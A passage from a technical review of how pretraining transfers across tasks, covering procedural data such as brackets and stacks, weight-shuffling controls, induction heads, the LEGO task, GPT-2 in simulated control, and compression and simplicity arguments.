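The effect on reasoning was less impressive. On GSM8K, the share of problems a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. The improvement in programming was not statistically significant on the main test. On BIG-Bench Lite, the score with four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. Lee and colleagues adjusted that score for guessing, but allowing several attempts at multiple-choice questions may still favour a model whose answers vary more.

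Procedural data may be especially useful when the training text is of poor quality. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) corrupted the text used to train a model with one billion weights. When the model first trained on only 65 million synthetic tokens, it needed up to 49% less of this text to match the baseline.

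### Brackets before pictures

Meaningless symbols also help networks that never see any text. In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a Vision Transformer to fill in missing closing brackets, then trained it on ImageNet as usual. Using 1% of the training budget for brackets raised accuracy from 77.5% to 79.2%. A model trained this way could match the ordinary one with 28% fewer image examples.

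On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they compared several kinds of symbols:

| First stage | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 68.5 |
| Nested brackets | 72.0 |
| Crossing brackets | 70.1 |
| Nested brackets, shuffled | 67.2 |
| Copied strings | 66.4 |

As with text, training on brackets helped while training on shuffled or copied sequences did not, although here nested brackets worked better than crossing ones. The same features of the data therefore seem to matter for quite different tasks.

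Luo and Shen's GPT-2 gained 2.3 points on ImageNet from text pretraining, while a different network gained 1.7 points from pretraining on brackets. The gains aren't directly comparable because the networks differ, but the gain from brackets suggests that much of the benefit of text may not require language.

Even brackets may not be necessary. Shinnick and colleagues also tested a method that uses no data and instead sets the initial attention weights with a formula, so that they resemble those of trained networks. It reached 78.7% on ImageNet and achieved more than two thirds of the gain from brackets.

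### Why a stack works and a queue fails

The clearest evidence for a gain in a reasoning skill comes from *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, September 2026). They trained models with 135 million and 360 million weights on stack data, then on educational web text, and finally on questions that need several steps, such as where the director of a certain film was born. The model has to find the director, then the birthplace.

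They scored answers by F1, which combines the share of the model's words that appear in the correct answer with the share of the correct answer's words that the model gives. If the correct answer is "Marie Curie" and the model answers "Curie", those shares are 100% and 50%, and the F1 is 67.

On MuSiQue, which is the hardest of the three question sets to answer by shortcuts, stack training raised the smaller model's F1 from 38.1 to 42.0. The gains on the other two sets were 2.2 and 0.9 points. These gains came from questions where each step depends on the last. Scores did not consistently improve on questions that compare two separate facts, such as which of two films is older.

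Shinnick and colleagues replaced the stack with a queue to find out what a model learns from the stack. Suppose the operations are push A, push B, pop, push C. A stack removes the newest item first, so the pop removes B. This leaves C on top of A at the end, and the correct output is "C A". A queue removes the oldest item first, so the same pop removes A, and the correct output is "B C".

Queue training left the model worse at multi-step questions than no procedural training. The study doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that a model can solve the queue task with an easy shortcut, by counting the pops, skipping that many items and copying the rest. If the pop in the example came after push C instead, the queue would still end as "B C", but the stack would end as "B A". The stack task therefore requires the model to work out which push each pop cancels, much like matching brackets.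 This explanation would fit the failure of copying as preparation for text and images.

Shinnick and colleagues also kept the stack but shuffled its final contents. This retained most of the benefit, which suggests that working out which items remain matters more than listing them in the right order.

A cleaner test used artificial chains. The model receives ten links, such as a→b and b→c, in random order and has to name the item up to four steps ahead of a given one. Small models trained on the stack before text learned this almost perfectly. Those trained only on text still made mistakes on four-step questions.

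The stack data helps most when it comes before language pretraining. Inserting it partway through gave smaller gains, and using it afterwards gave none. Late stack training may fail partly because it damages what the model has already learned from text. At the highest of three learning rates, it lowered F1 on MuSiQue to 23.6, while at the lowest rate the score stayed close to the baseline. Mixing text into the late stage would help show how much of the failure comes from this damage and how much from a real need for early training.

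### What perplexity misses

The model that gained 3.9 points on MuSiQue had about the same text-prediction loss as the baseline, and the larger model's loss was slightly worse. The queue-trained model also had a similar loss, though it did much worse on the questions.

This can happen because perplexity averages over every token, and few tokens in ordinary text depend on several steps of reasoning. Suppose one token in a thousand does, and a better model doubles the probability it gives to each such token. The average loss falls by only 0.0007, which lowers perplexity by 0.07%. A developer who judged training data by perplexity alone would probably not notice the improvement.

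Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, found an even larger mismatch. They trained models with 254 million weights on about 2.5 billion procedural tokens and then about 100 billion tokens of text. One kind of procedural data was logical derivations. The model sees some premises and a goal, and predicts the next step. For example, it can derive "Q" from "P implies Q" and "P".

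| First stage | Perplexity | Average on 17 skill tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.18 | 77.3 |
| Set, sort and union | 11.09 | 76.8 |
| Brackets | 11.07 | 80.3 |
| Logical derivations | 11.07 | 87.4 |

Training on brackets and training on logic led to the same perplexity, but scores on skills such as changing word forms and understanding short passages differed by seven points. Training on set, sort and union data improved perplexity but not these skills.

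The size of the gap is less certain than it appears in the table. Cheng and colleagues kept only tests on which at least one model with procedural pretraining reached 80%. This rule would exclude any test on which only the ordinary model reached 80%, which biases the average against that model. The rule can't easily explain the gap between the logic and brackets models, since a score of 80% from either was enough to keep a test. Logical derivations are also not quite meaningless, because their steps are valid inferences even though their symbols are arbitrary. The logic model was therefore trained directly on a form of reasoning.

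### Small models and long training

All of these models are tiny compared with current frontier models, which learn from trillions of tokens. A small network with little text has the most to gain from a good starting point, so the benefit might disappear with more training. The table compares the largest or longest runs from four of the studies:

| Procedural data | Model weights | Text tokens per weight | Fall in perplexity |
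|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 1.3 billion | 5 | 5% |
| Neural cellular automata | 3 billion | 33 | 6% |
| Stack | 360 million | 20 | None |
| Brackets or logic | 254 million | About 430 | 1% |

Increasing model size alone doesn't seem to remove the benefit. When Lee and colleagues went from 1.6 billion to 3 billion weights and increased the text to match, the improvement in perplexity grew from 4% to 6%. Very long training may shrink the benefit, since Cheng and colleagues found an improvement of only 1%, but they used different data and a smaller model. Nobody has varied the length of training this widely with the automata.

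The skill gains lasted better. The lead gained from logical derivations remained after 100 billion tokens of text, and the stack-trained model stayed ahead on multi-step questions at every checkpoint Shinnick and colleagues tested, up to 2.7 billion tokens. Still, a model with 135 million weights struggles with questions that a large one answers easily. Frontier models may already learn multi-step reasoning from the text, code and mathematics in their training data, in which case training on a stack would add little.

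## What in the pretrained weights does the work?

Pretraining on English prose, nested brackets or simulated stacks can prepare a network for very different tasks. One explanation is that pretraining leaves the weights at a size that makes later training easier. Another is that it builds computations that later tasks can reuse, such as finding an earlier copy of a token. Both seem to happen. Looking up items and following chains depend on precise patterns in the weights, while much of the gain in simulated control probably comes from easier training.

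Shuffling the pretrained weights can show whether their sizes alone explain the transfer or their arrangement matters too. Randomly reordering the numbers in a weight matrix keeps their average and spread but destroys whatever the matrix had learned to compute. If the shuffled network learns a new task as well as the original, the sizes of the weights were enough. If it learns no better than a randomly initialized network, their arrangement mattered.

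### Random weights of the right size

Lu and colleagues ran a similar test on their frozen GPT-2. They measured the mean and standard deviation of the trained weights in each layer, then drew new random weights with the same statistics. As before, the attention and feedforward layers stayed frozen. These are the accuracies, in percent:

| Task | Default random weights | Random weights with GPT-2's statistics | GPT-2's own weights |
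|---|---|---|---|
| Bit memory | 75.8 | 100 | 100 |
| ListOps | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.4 |
| MNIST | 91.7 | 97.2 | 98.0 |
| Protein folds | 9.3 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.7 | 56.5 | 68.2 |
| CIFAR-10 by pixel | 36.1 | 33.1 | 38.6 |

Lu and colleagues concluded that a simple change to the random weights can't reproduce the benefits of pretraining on text. The two CIFAR-10 results support this, since networks with GPT-2's weight statistics did worse than those with default weights. But the same statistics recovered all of pretraining's gain on bit memory, three quarters of it on ListOps and half of it on proteins.

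The bit memory task seems to test a learned skill, finding the string that matches a partly hidden copy. A model that repeats the visible half of the bits and guesses the rest gets 75% right. The default random network scored 75.8%, so it can hardly have used the matching string. Random weights with GPT-2's statistics solved the task perfectly, which is surprising because they contained no computation learned from text.

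A rough calculation suggests why. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which makes its own comparison between positions. A head turns the vector at position $i$ into a query $q_i$ and the vector at each position $j$ into a key $k_j$. It then gives position $j$ the weight

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query, 64 in the smallest GPT-2. The default random weights have a standard deviation of 0.02. For typical inputs, the exponents then have a standard deviation of only about 0.3, so every position gets a similar weight and the head can't pick out one string. Making the query and key matrices four times as large makes the exponents 16 times as large, which lets a head concentrate on a few positions. Training had made GPT-2's weights considerably larger than the default, and that may be all the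 frozen layers needed for this task.

All these figures come from single runs at one learning rate, and the MNIST gain also appeared when Rothermel and colleagues gave the default random network a better learning rate.

### How much of the benefit is size alone?

Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, measured the effect of weight size in networks that they went on to train in full. They used T5-Small, a transformer with 60 million weights, and six tasks: summarising news, answering questions about a passage, translating Java into C#, predicting the ingredients of a chemical reaction, and two tasks that turn questions into formal queries. For each starting point, they calculated what share of the benefit of text pretraining it provided:

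$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{score from random weights}}{\text{score from text-trained weights} - \text{score from random weights}}$$

Pretraining on Set, a synthetic task in which the model repeats a list without its duplicates, provided on average 65% of the benefit of pretraining on text. Wu and colleagues then replaced each weight matrix of a synthetically pretrained network with random numbers of the same mean and standard deviation. These statistics alone provided 39% of the benefit. They came from networks trained on synthetic data, so the 39% does not measure how much of text's benefit comes from the size of text-trained weights.

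The results for one of the query tasks help separate size from structure. A network with default random weights got 38.6% of the queries exactly right, and the text-trained one got 81.0%. The synthetic data gave these scores:

| Pretraining data | Intact weights | Statistics only |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a list | 68.6 | 67.8 |
| Removing duplicates | 71.7 | 66.6 |
| Substituting symbols in rules | 73.7 | 66.1 |

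When only the statistics of the pretrained weights were kept, all three kinds of data led to nearly the same score. With the weights intact, the more complicated tasks led to higher scores, so their extra benefit must come from how the weights are arranged. The scores for summarising news followed the same pattern.

Part of the effect of size comes from the learned scale in the layer norms before attention. T5 starts the scale in every layer norm at 1, but after synthetic pretraining, the scale before attention had fallen below 0.4 in most layers. When Wu and colleagues set it to 0.2 in an otherwise ordinary random network, the score on the query task rose from 38.6% to 56.4%. The summarising score, which counts words shared with a reference summary, rose from 18.9 to 28.2.

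This may be because the scale multiplies both the queries and the keys. At 0.2, their products shrink to a twenty-fifth of their former size, so each head starts by averaging almost evenly over all positions. That is probably better than starting with a lot of weight on a few arbitrary positions, as long as training can later teach the heads to focus. Training could do much less of this in Lu and colleagues' frozen network, which may be why larger weights helped there.

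Wu and colleagues used whichever of three learning rates worked best for the random baseline, so a poorly tuned baseline is unlikely to explain these gains. But the lower scale barely improved code translation or chemical reaction prediction, the two tasks furthest from ordinary language.

### Shuffled weights in 2026

The general size of the weights matters much less on tasks that require finding one exact item. Jiang and colleagues pretrained small transformers on brackets and other procedural data, shuffled the weights within each layer, and then trained the models on tasks such as recall, addition and sorting. Shuffling sharply reduced accuracy. Accuracy also fell quickly as they added random noise to the unshuffled weights, which is hard to explain if only the weights' general size matters.

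They also found that pretrained attention heads put most of their weight on a few positions, and that transferring only the most sharply focused heads worked at least as well as transferring all of them. But rewarding an ordinary network for sharp attention during training did not reproduce the gain, so the heads apparently have to focus on the right positions.

Shinnick and colleagues found that the size of the weights had a small effect on how well a network learned to follow artificial chains of links. They shuffled the weights of a stack-trained network and, in a separate test, replaced them with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Both versions learned somewhat better than a network with ordinary random weights but much less well than the intact one, especially on longer chains.

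The tasks may explain much of the difference between these results and the 39% from 2022. A network can improve at summarising without doing any one operation exactly, but following four links requires four correct lookups. T5's default starting weights may also have been unusually poor, in which case choosing a better size for them would have helped more.

### How a network copies from earlier in a sequence

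Copying is one of the simplest computations that a later task could reuse. For example, given the sequence 7, 2, 9, 7, two attention heads in successive layers can predict 2, the number that followed the earlier 7.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 7 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Added by the first head | – | 7 came before | 2 came before | 9 came before |

At every position, the first head attends to the previous position and copies the token there into the current vector. The vector at position 2 now contains its own token, 2, and the information that 7 came before it.

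The second head makes its query at position 4 from the current token, 7, and compares it with keys made from the information in the bottom row. Only position 2 matches, so the head attends there and copies that position's own token, which raises the probability that the next token is 2.

Researchers call the second head an induction head. It matches tokens regardless of their meaning, so it works even with tokens that never appeared together in training. Names and phrases often recur in ordinary text, so training on language strongly favors this kind of copying.

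The recall task in Jiang and colleagues' experiments is almost the same problem, with a key in place of the 7 and its value in place of the 2. The bracket-trained networks could therefore have been reusing an induction head from pretraining.

A network can't learn to copy in this way from independent random tokens, because earlier tokens never help it predict the next one.

### Attention and depth in the frozen GPT-2

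Lu and colleagues looked for signs of reuse in the first attention layer of their frozen GPT-2. On XOR, the text-trained network attended to the two bits that determine each output digit, even though its attention layers stayed frozen during training on the task.

The frozen random network showed a weaker form of the same pattern, so the pattern is not as good evidence for reuse as it seems. Training the input layer, positional embeddings and layer norms was apparently enough to direct random heads to the right bits. On bit memory, the text-trained heads attended to the string that resembled the partly hidden copy, but random weights with GPT-2's statistics had also solved that task. Lu and colleagues found no easily interpretable patterns on the other tasks.

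The effect of depth is harder to dismiss. They kept only the first few layers of each network, left a random input layer untrained, and trained just the layer norms and the output layer. The accuracies on ListOps were:

| Layers kept | Text-trained (%) | Random (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 17 |
| 2 | 36 | 16 |
| 6 | 38 | 35 |

Several failed models scored around 17% on this benchmark, which is probably the score a network gets without using the list. With two layers, the text-trained network came within two points of its six-layer score, while the random one learned almost nothing. When only the output layer was trainable, the text-trained network reached 33% with six layers, while the random one stayed at 17% even with 24 layers.

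Text-trained layers therefore combine information from different positions much sooner. They may not do so with computations learned from text, because larger weights could have the same effect. The test with matched statistics doesn't rule this out, since it used the full 12 layers. Leaving the input layer untrained also put the random network at a disadvantage, since Zhong and Andreas solved several tasks with random two-layer transformers by training their embeddings. The ListOps data lacked closing brackets, so a high score doesn't show that either network handled nesting.

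### Imitating BERT's attention by hand

*Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* (Zhang, Backurs and colleagues, 2022) provides more direct evidence for reuse. LEGO is a reasoning task made of short assignments in random order, such as "c = −b; a = +1; b = −a". The model has to give the value of every variable, here 1 for a, −1 for b and 1 for c. In the main experiments, each problem had 12 variables. Training provided answers for only the first six in the chain, but the test covered all 12.

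Pretrained BERT learned in far fewer passes through the data than a randomly initialised one and did much better on the variables beyond the sixth. Replacing symbols such as "=" and "−" with arbitrary tokens made no difference, so the benefit didn't come from the symbols' usual meanings.

Even before fine-tuning, some of BERT's heads connected each token with its other occurrences, such as the two b's in the example. Other heads connected each token with its close neighbours, such as the b and a in "b = −a". Solving a chain requires both kinds of connection, because the model has to carry the value of a from one assignment to another, then across the equals sign.

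Zhang and colleagues tested whether these two patterns were enough. They took a randomly initialised BERT, picked two heads in every layer, and wrote down the attention they wanted. For one head, the target was

$$A_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if tokens } i \text{ and } j \text{ are identical and } i \neq j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with each row then rescaled to add up to 1. For the other, the target gave a token and its two neighbours on each side fixed weights in the proportions 1, 2, 4, 2, 1. They trained the heads to match these targets on sequences of random tokens, so the network saw no English and no LEGO problems at this stage.

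Imitating these patterns recovered much of pretrained BERT's advantage. On a harder version of LEGO, in which each variable has six possible values, the network with imitated patterns matched or beat pretrained BERT. It also avoided a shortcut that ordinary randomly initialized networks learned first, which is to find the last variable's value by counting all the minus signs instead of following the chain. The shortcut fails when the problem changes slightly.

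The experiment has some weaknesses. Accuracy varied considerably between runs, and the single learning rate of 0.00005 may have suited pretrained BERT better than a random network. Training heads to imitate a pattern also changes the size of their weights, and training them to imitate useless patterns would have been a good control for this effect. But Jiang and colleagues did not get the same benefit from generally sharp attention, which makes it more likely that the specific patterns matter. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) still uses LEGO and describes the two patterns as powerful for solving it.

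If the specific patterns do matter, BERT reuses something from its pretraining that is simple enough to specify in a few lines of mathematics. Text is one way to learn it, but probably not a very efficient one. The Vision Transformer result also suggests that what is reused is simple, since a formula for the model's attention weights gave more than two thirds of the benefit of brackets.

### Inside a GPT-2 that learned to hop

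Controlling a body involves no repeated symbols to match, so it isn't obvious what a controller could reuse. *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality* (Takagi, 2022) followed up Reid and colleagues' experiments by examining the networks before and after fine-tuning. Takagi fine-tuned GPT-2, the image-trained iGPT and a randomly initialized network with GPT-2's architecture on the medium datasets for three bodies, without Reid and colleagues' extra losses. GPT-2 scored 79.5 on the Hopper and the random network scored 67.7. On the HalfCheetah and Walker2d, their scores differed by only 0.2.

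To see how much fine-tuning changed what each layer computes, Takagi used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity between two sets of activations. Let $X$ contain a layer's activations before fine-tuning, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and let $Y$ contain its activations for the same inputs afterwards. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

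where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets are the same apart from rotation and overall scaling, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. With a single neuron it equals the squared correlation, so a correlation of 0.8 gives a CKA of 0.64.

CKA was low in nearly all of GPT-2's layers and higher in the random network. Fine-tuning had therefore largely replaced GPT-2's representations, even though most of its weights barely changed. This is possible because the new input layers feed in vectors unlike those for words, the shallowest layers changed more than the rest, and residual connections carry these changes through the whole network.

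Takagi suggested that GPT-2 reuses knowledge held in its unchanged weights. It may, but iGPT's weights also barely changed, and iGPT learned almost nothing. Takagi also found that gradients from different training examples conflicted more strongly in both pretrained networks than in the randomly initialized one. The weights could therefore have stayed nearly the same either because they were useful or because training had difficulty changing them.

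### Learning to hop from a single time step

In the most striking experiment, Takagi gave the networks only the current time step instead of the last 20. These are the normalised scores:

| Body | GPT-2 | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 83.7 | −0.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 47.7 | 49.0 |
| Walker2d | 69.0 | 69.1 |

GPT-2 also learned much faster than the random network on all three bodies. After a tenth of the training, its returns were already high, while the random network's were still low.

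Takagi concluded that GPT-2 had acquired "context-like information" from text, which made up for the missing time steps. It is hard to see what this information could be, since web text contains nothing about how a simulated leg just moved. Copying from earlier steps can't explain the result either, because the model was given only one time step.

A failed training run seems more likely. The current state includes the Hopper's angles and velocities, which should be enough for hopping, and the random network learned to control the other two bodies from a single step of input. The analysis used one seed, so the 84-point difference may mostly reflect one unlucky run. Even if the difference is reproducible, a network that trains more easily would produce the same pattern as one that reuses something from text.

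Takagi also replaced one of the random network's 12 blocks (each an attention layer and a feedforward layer) with the matching block from GPT-2. Replacing any block except the second made the network learn the Hopper task faster. An induction head depends on an earlier layer, so a single transplanted block is unlikely to contain a working copying mechanism, but better-sized weights could help in almost any position. Transplanting a block with shuffled weights would test whether weight size explains the gain.

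He also found that GPT-2's heads attended about as far back after fine-tuning as before, which he took as further evidence that they reuse a way of handling context. But with only one time step in the context, the heads can attend to at most three tokens, so the distances can show little about long-range context.

### Why image pretraining failed

Gradient clipping may have contributed to iGPT's failure. It shrinks all the gradients by the same factor whenever their combined length exceeds a limit, which is 0.25 in Reid and colleagues' code. Takagi found that iGPT's gradients were constantly at this limit, and that most of their length came from the first layer norm. If that layer's gradient has a length of 10 and the gradient for the rest of the network has a length of 0.1, clipping multiplies both by about 0.025, which reduces the second to about 0.0025.

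This is probably only part of the explanation, as Takagi suggests. Adam's rescaling of updates cancels any constant shrinking of the gradients, though clipping can still hurt training by giving large and small gradients the same weight.

### Random tokens and the case against reuse in control

Takagi's account of reuse is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' 20-seed experiments. In those, pretraining on independent random tokens, which contain no context to learn from, helped with control tasks at least as much as pretraining on Wikipedia did.

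Text-trained weights might still add something more specific in a larger, mostly frozen network such as LaMo. But the LaMo experiments compare pretrained weights only with random ones, not with shuffled GPT-2 weights, which would keep the same statistics. Lu and colleagues' results show how much that control can matter in a frozen network.

### Attention for code, feedforward layers for prose

Transferring only some of the layers shows where the benefit of procedural data is. Jiang and colleagues kept either the attention layers or the feedforward layers of a pretrained network and gave everything else new random weights. On the small tasks, they also combined attention layers from a network trained on Set data with feedforward layers from one trained on Rule 110. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

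| Pretrained layers kept | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
| All layers from Set | 18.9 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 93.5 |
| Attention from Set | 88.9 | 81.1 | 54.4 | 98.1 |
| Feedforward from Rule 110 | 8.7 | 63.1 | 70.5 | 77.1 |
| Attention from Set, feedforward from Rule 110 | 94.4 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 99.4 |

Set training produced very useful attention layers, but its feedforward layers hurt performance. Transferring only the attention layers, rather than the full network, raised recall from 19% to 89%. Full transfer can therefore make pretraining look useless even when some layers have learned something valuable.

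Jiang and colleagues describe this knowledge as modular, but the results for reversed addition don't fit that description very well. Attention from Set and feedforward layers from Rule 110 each did worse than no pretraining when used alone, but better when combined. How useful one part is seems to depend on what the other contains.

In larger networks, the best layers to keep depended on the later training data. Attention layers helped most for Java code without documentation, and feedforward layers helped most for ordinary prose. Keeping both types was generally best for code mixed with explanations and for mathematics problems written partly in words. A model that kept only the feedforward layers needed 42% of the web text to match the baseline, compared with 55% for one that kept all of the procedurally trained layers.

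The result for code fits the idea of reusable lookups, since variable names and brackets constantly refer back to earlier ones. The result for prose is more puzzling, because researchers generally think that feedforward layers store facts, and procedural data contains no facts about the world. Better-sized weights are one possible explanation. The shuffling tests don't rule this out for prose, since they covered only the small tasks.

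### Which explanation fits which result?

Reuse is the better explanation for recall, chains of links and LEGO. Destroying the arrangement of the weights removes most of the benefit of pretraining on recall and chains of links, and supplying the right attention patterns creates much of it on LEGO. These are also the tasks where we can specify exactly what the network must compute.

In control, easier training explains more of the evidence. It accounts for the gains from random tokens, the gains in a Q-learning network without attention, and GPT-2's fast learning from a single time step. The size of the weights may be only part of the mechanism, because pretraining could also arrange them in a way that is easy to adjust but computes nothing useful for hopping.

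Image tasks seem to benefit from both the size of the pretrained weights and their arrangement. Replacing the frozen network's weights with random ones that had GPT-2's statistics made it worse at classifying photographs, so the benefit there depends on how training on text arranged the weights. But when Luo and Shen fine-tuned all of GPT-2's weights, the text-pretrained model was also much better at memorising random labels, which requires no knowledge of pictures. Repeating that test with shuffled weights would show how much of the advantage comes from the size of the weights.

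## Do unrelated domains share structure that any good predictor learns?

Text, images and speech share some structure, and large language models can use it. But no single shared property explains which data helps with which task. Researchers have considered the simplicity of real data, the statistics of language, a common representation of the world, and a common region of weight space. Each fits some of the experiments, but none easily explains why random symbols helped with simulated control.

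### Prediction as compression

A model that predicts data well can also compress it. If the model gives the next symbol a probability of $p$, an ideal code needs $-\log_2 p$ bits to record that symbol, so expected symbols are cheap and surprising ones are expensive. A whole sequence takes

$$\ell(x_1, \dots, x_n) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

bits. This is the next-token loss added up over the sequence and expressed in bits, so training a model to predict text also trains it to compress text.

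Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, work through an example with the four letters AIXI. Their model gives A a probability of 0.45 and gives I a probability of 0.6 after A, so "AI" has a probability of 0.27. The whole word has a probability of about 0.019, and $-\log_2 0.019$ is 5.7 bits. Arithmetic coding turns this probability into a code by giving each possible word an interval between 0 and 1 as wide as the word's probability. AIXI gets the interval from 0.322 to 0.341, which can be identified with seven bits, compared with the 32 bits that ordinary text storage would use.

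They then compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. They cut the data into pieces of 2,048 bytes and converted the bytes of images and sound into text characters, so the language models needed no new input layer and no further training. These are the compressed sizes as a percentage of the original:

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Random data |
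|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNG (made for images) | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 | 103.2 |
| FLAC (made for audio) | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 | 107.2 |
| Transformer trained on Wikipedia, 200,000 weights | 30.9 | 194.0 | 146.6 | 195.5 |
| Transformer trained on Wikipedia, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 103.2 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 |

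Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model trained mainly on text, compressed both images and speech better than formats designed for them. The study's abstract says it reduced images to 43.4% and speech to 16.4% of their original size, but these figures are lower than those in the study's table. The percentages exclude the model itself, which takes up 140 gigabytes. That makes Chinchilla impractical for storing one gigabyte of pictures, but it doesn't change how well the model predicts them.

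The small transformers show that learning to predict text isn't enough to compress other kinds of data. Both made image and speech files larger, and the one that compressed Wikipedia better did worse on everything else. Chinchilla is far bigger and was trained on books, websites and code, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of varied training data. Delétang and colleagues attribute its success to in-context learning, since compression improved as the model saw more of each piece of data. On this account, Chinchilla had learned to pick up new patterns quickly, so it didn't need to have learned the patterns in pixels beforehand.

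The result for speech also depended on the recording format. Delétang and colleagues had reduced each sound sample from 16 bits to 8. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) reports tests of Llama 2 on a wider range of recordings in both formats. FLAC did better in all but two of the tests, both on 8-bit recordings. A larger Llama 2 often compressed worse than the smaller one.

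### Simplicity and the no-free-lunch theorem

In 1996, David Wolpert proved that all learning methods get exactly 50% of unseen examples right when averaged over every possible way of labelling examples 0 or 1. This is because, whatever labels a method has already seen, half of the labellings that fit them give the next example a 0 and half give it a 1. If all labellings were equally likely in practice, nothing learned from text could help with images.

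Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that this average is taken over datasets that are almost all noise. They use Kolmogorov complexity, $K(x)$, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$. A million alternating 0s and 1s need only a very short program, while a million coin tosses almost always need one nearly a million bits long. For a random string of $n$ bits,

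$$P\big(K(x) \le n - k\big) \le 2^{1-k}$$

so the chance of shortening it by even 20 bits is less than one in 500,000. Real datasets compress far more than that. A learner that prefers simple patterns can therefore do well on the data that exists and badly on noise, which nobody needs to predict.

Goldblum and colleagues also found this preference in trained networks. They generated number sequences from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from $(2+i) \times i$. The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially as the sequence's formula got longer, and larger versions favoured simple sequences more strongly. Networks designed for photographs even did well on tables about flight delays and advertising clicks when the tables were rearranged as pictures.

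This answers the theorem well but doesn't explain transfer well. Goldblum and colleagues found that a randomly initialised GPT-2 already prefers repetitive sequences, and that training on text just strengthens the preference. Only that increase could explain why text-trained weights do better than random ones.

Some results count against simplicity as the main factor in transfer. If it were, most structured data would prepare a network for most other structured data, and noise would not help. Pretraining on random symbols did make a model worse at learning text, as expected, but it improved simulated control. Differences between simple tasks are even harder to explain. A few lines of code can generate either stack data or queue data, yet stack data helped with multi-step questions and queue data did harm. Copying a string is about as simple as a rule can be, but it didn't prepare networks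 for text or images.

A short program may still be hard for a transformer to imitate, so what counts as simple depends on the network as well as the data. Goldblum and colleagues point out that a transformer does a limited amount of computation per input and fails on some simple recursive problems.

### Skewed frequencies and bursts of repetition

Another explanation is that language has statistics which reward a useful way of learning. A few words are very common and most are very rare. If $r$ is a word's rank by frequency, its probability is roughly

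$$p(r) \propto \frac{1}{r^{\alpha}}$$

with $\alpha$ close to 1 in natural languages, so the most common word appears about ten times as often as the tenth. This is Zipf's law. Words also come in bursts. "Cabinet" might be missing from a hundred pages and then appear five times on one.

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues built these properties into non-language data. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence showed eight characters with their labels, then a ninth for the transformer to label. In bursty sequences, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the transformer could memorise the labels or look them up in the sequence.

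The main test used two new characters, labelled 0 and 1 at random, with four examples of each before the question, so memorising could not work. Transformers learned to use the examples only if the training data had both bursts and a large number of different characters. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 made the networks better at using examples and worse at remembering labels. They didn't do both well when all characters were equally common, but when the frequencies followed Zipf's law with an exponent of 1, they used the examples and also remembered the labels of the most common characters. LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks never did better than chance on the new characters.

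Chan and colleagues asked whether these statistics could explain why Reid and colleagues' text pretraining helped with control and image pretraining didn't. Later evidence suggests they can't. Pretraining on Wang and colleagues' Markov chain data, which had almost no skew and no bursts, helped more than pretraining on Wikipedia. The image-trained model's failure also looks more like a problem with its training than with its data.

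The explanation fits tasks that require looking something up better. Pretraining on nested brackets, which also rewards finding an earlier item, prepared models well for recall. But bursts alone weren't enough here either, since the gain disappeared when Jiang and colleagues shuffled the brackets, even though every repetition remained. There were also only four types of bracket, far fewer than the number of characters Chan and colleagues needed.

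The common factor in the two experiments is probably that memorising doesn't work well. In one, the network sees each rare character too seldom to remember its label easily, and in the other, the right closing bracket depends on what came earlier in the sequence. Both put pressure on the network to look back, which may be how it forms induction heads. If so, skewed frequencies and bursts are one of several ways to create that pressure.

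### Do good models converge on the same representation?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained on different data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A photograph and its caption are two views of the same scene, so a good image model and a good language model should represent the same pairs of scenes as similar. They expect convergence to increase with scale because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks can get closer to the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

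They support this with a mathematical argument about models that learn which things occur together. In such a model, the similarity between two vectors approaches the pointwise mutual information, up to a constant:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

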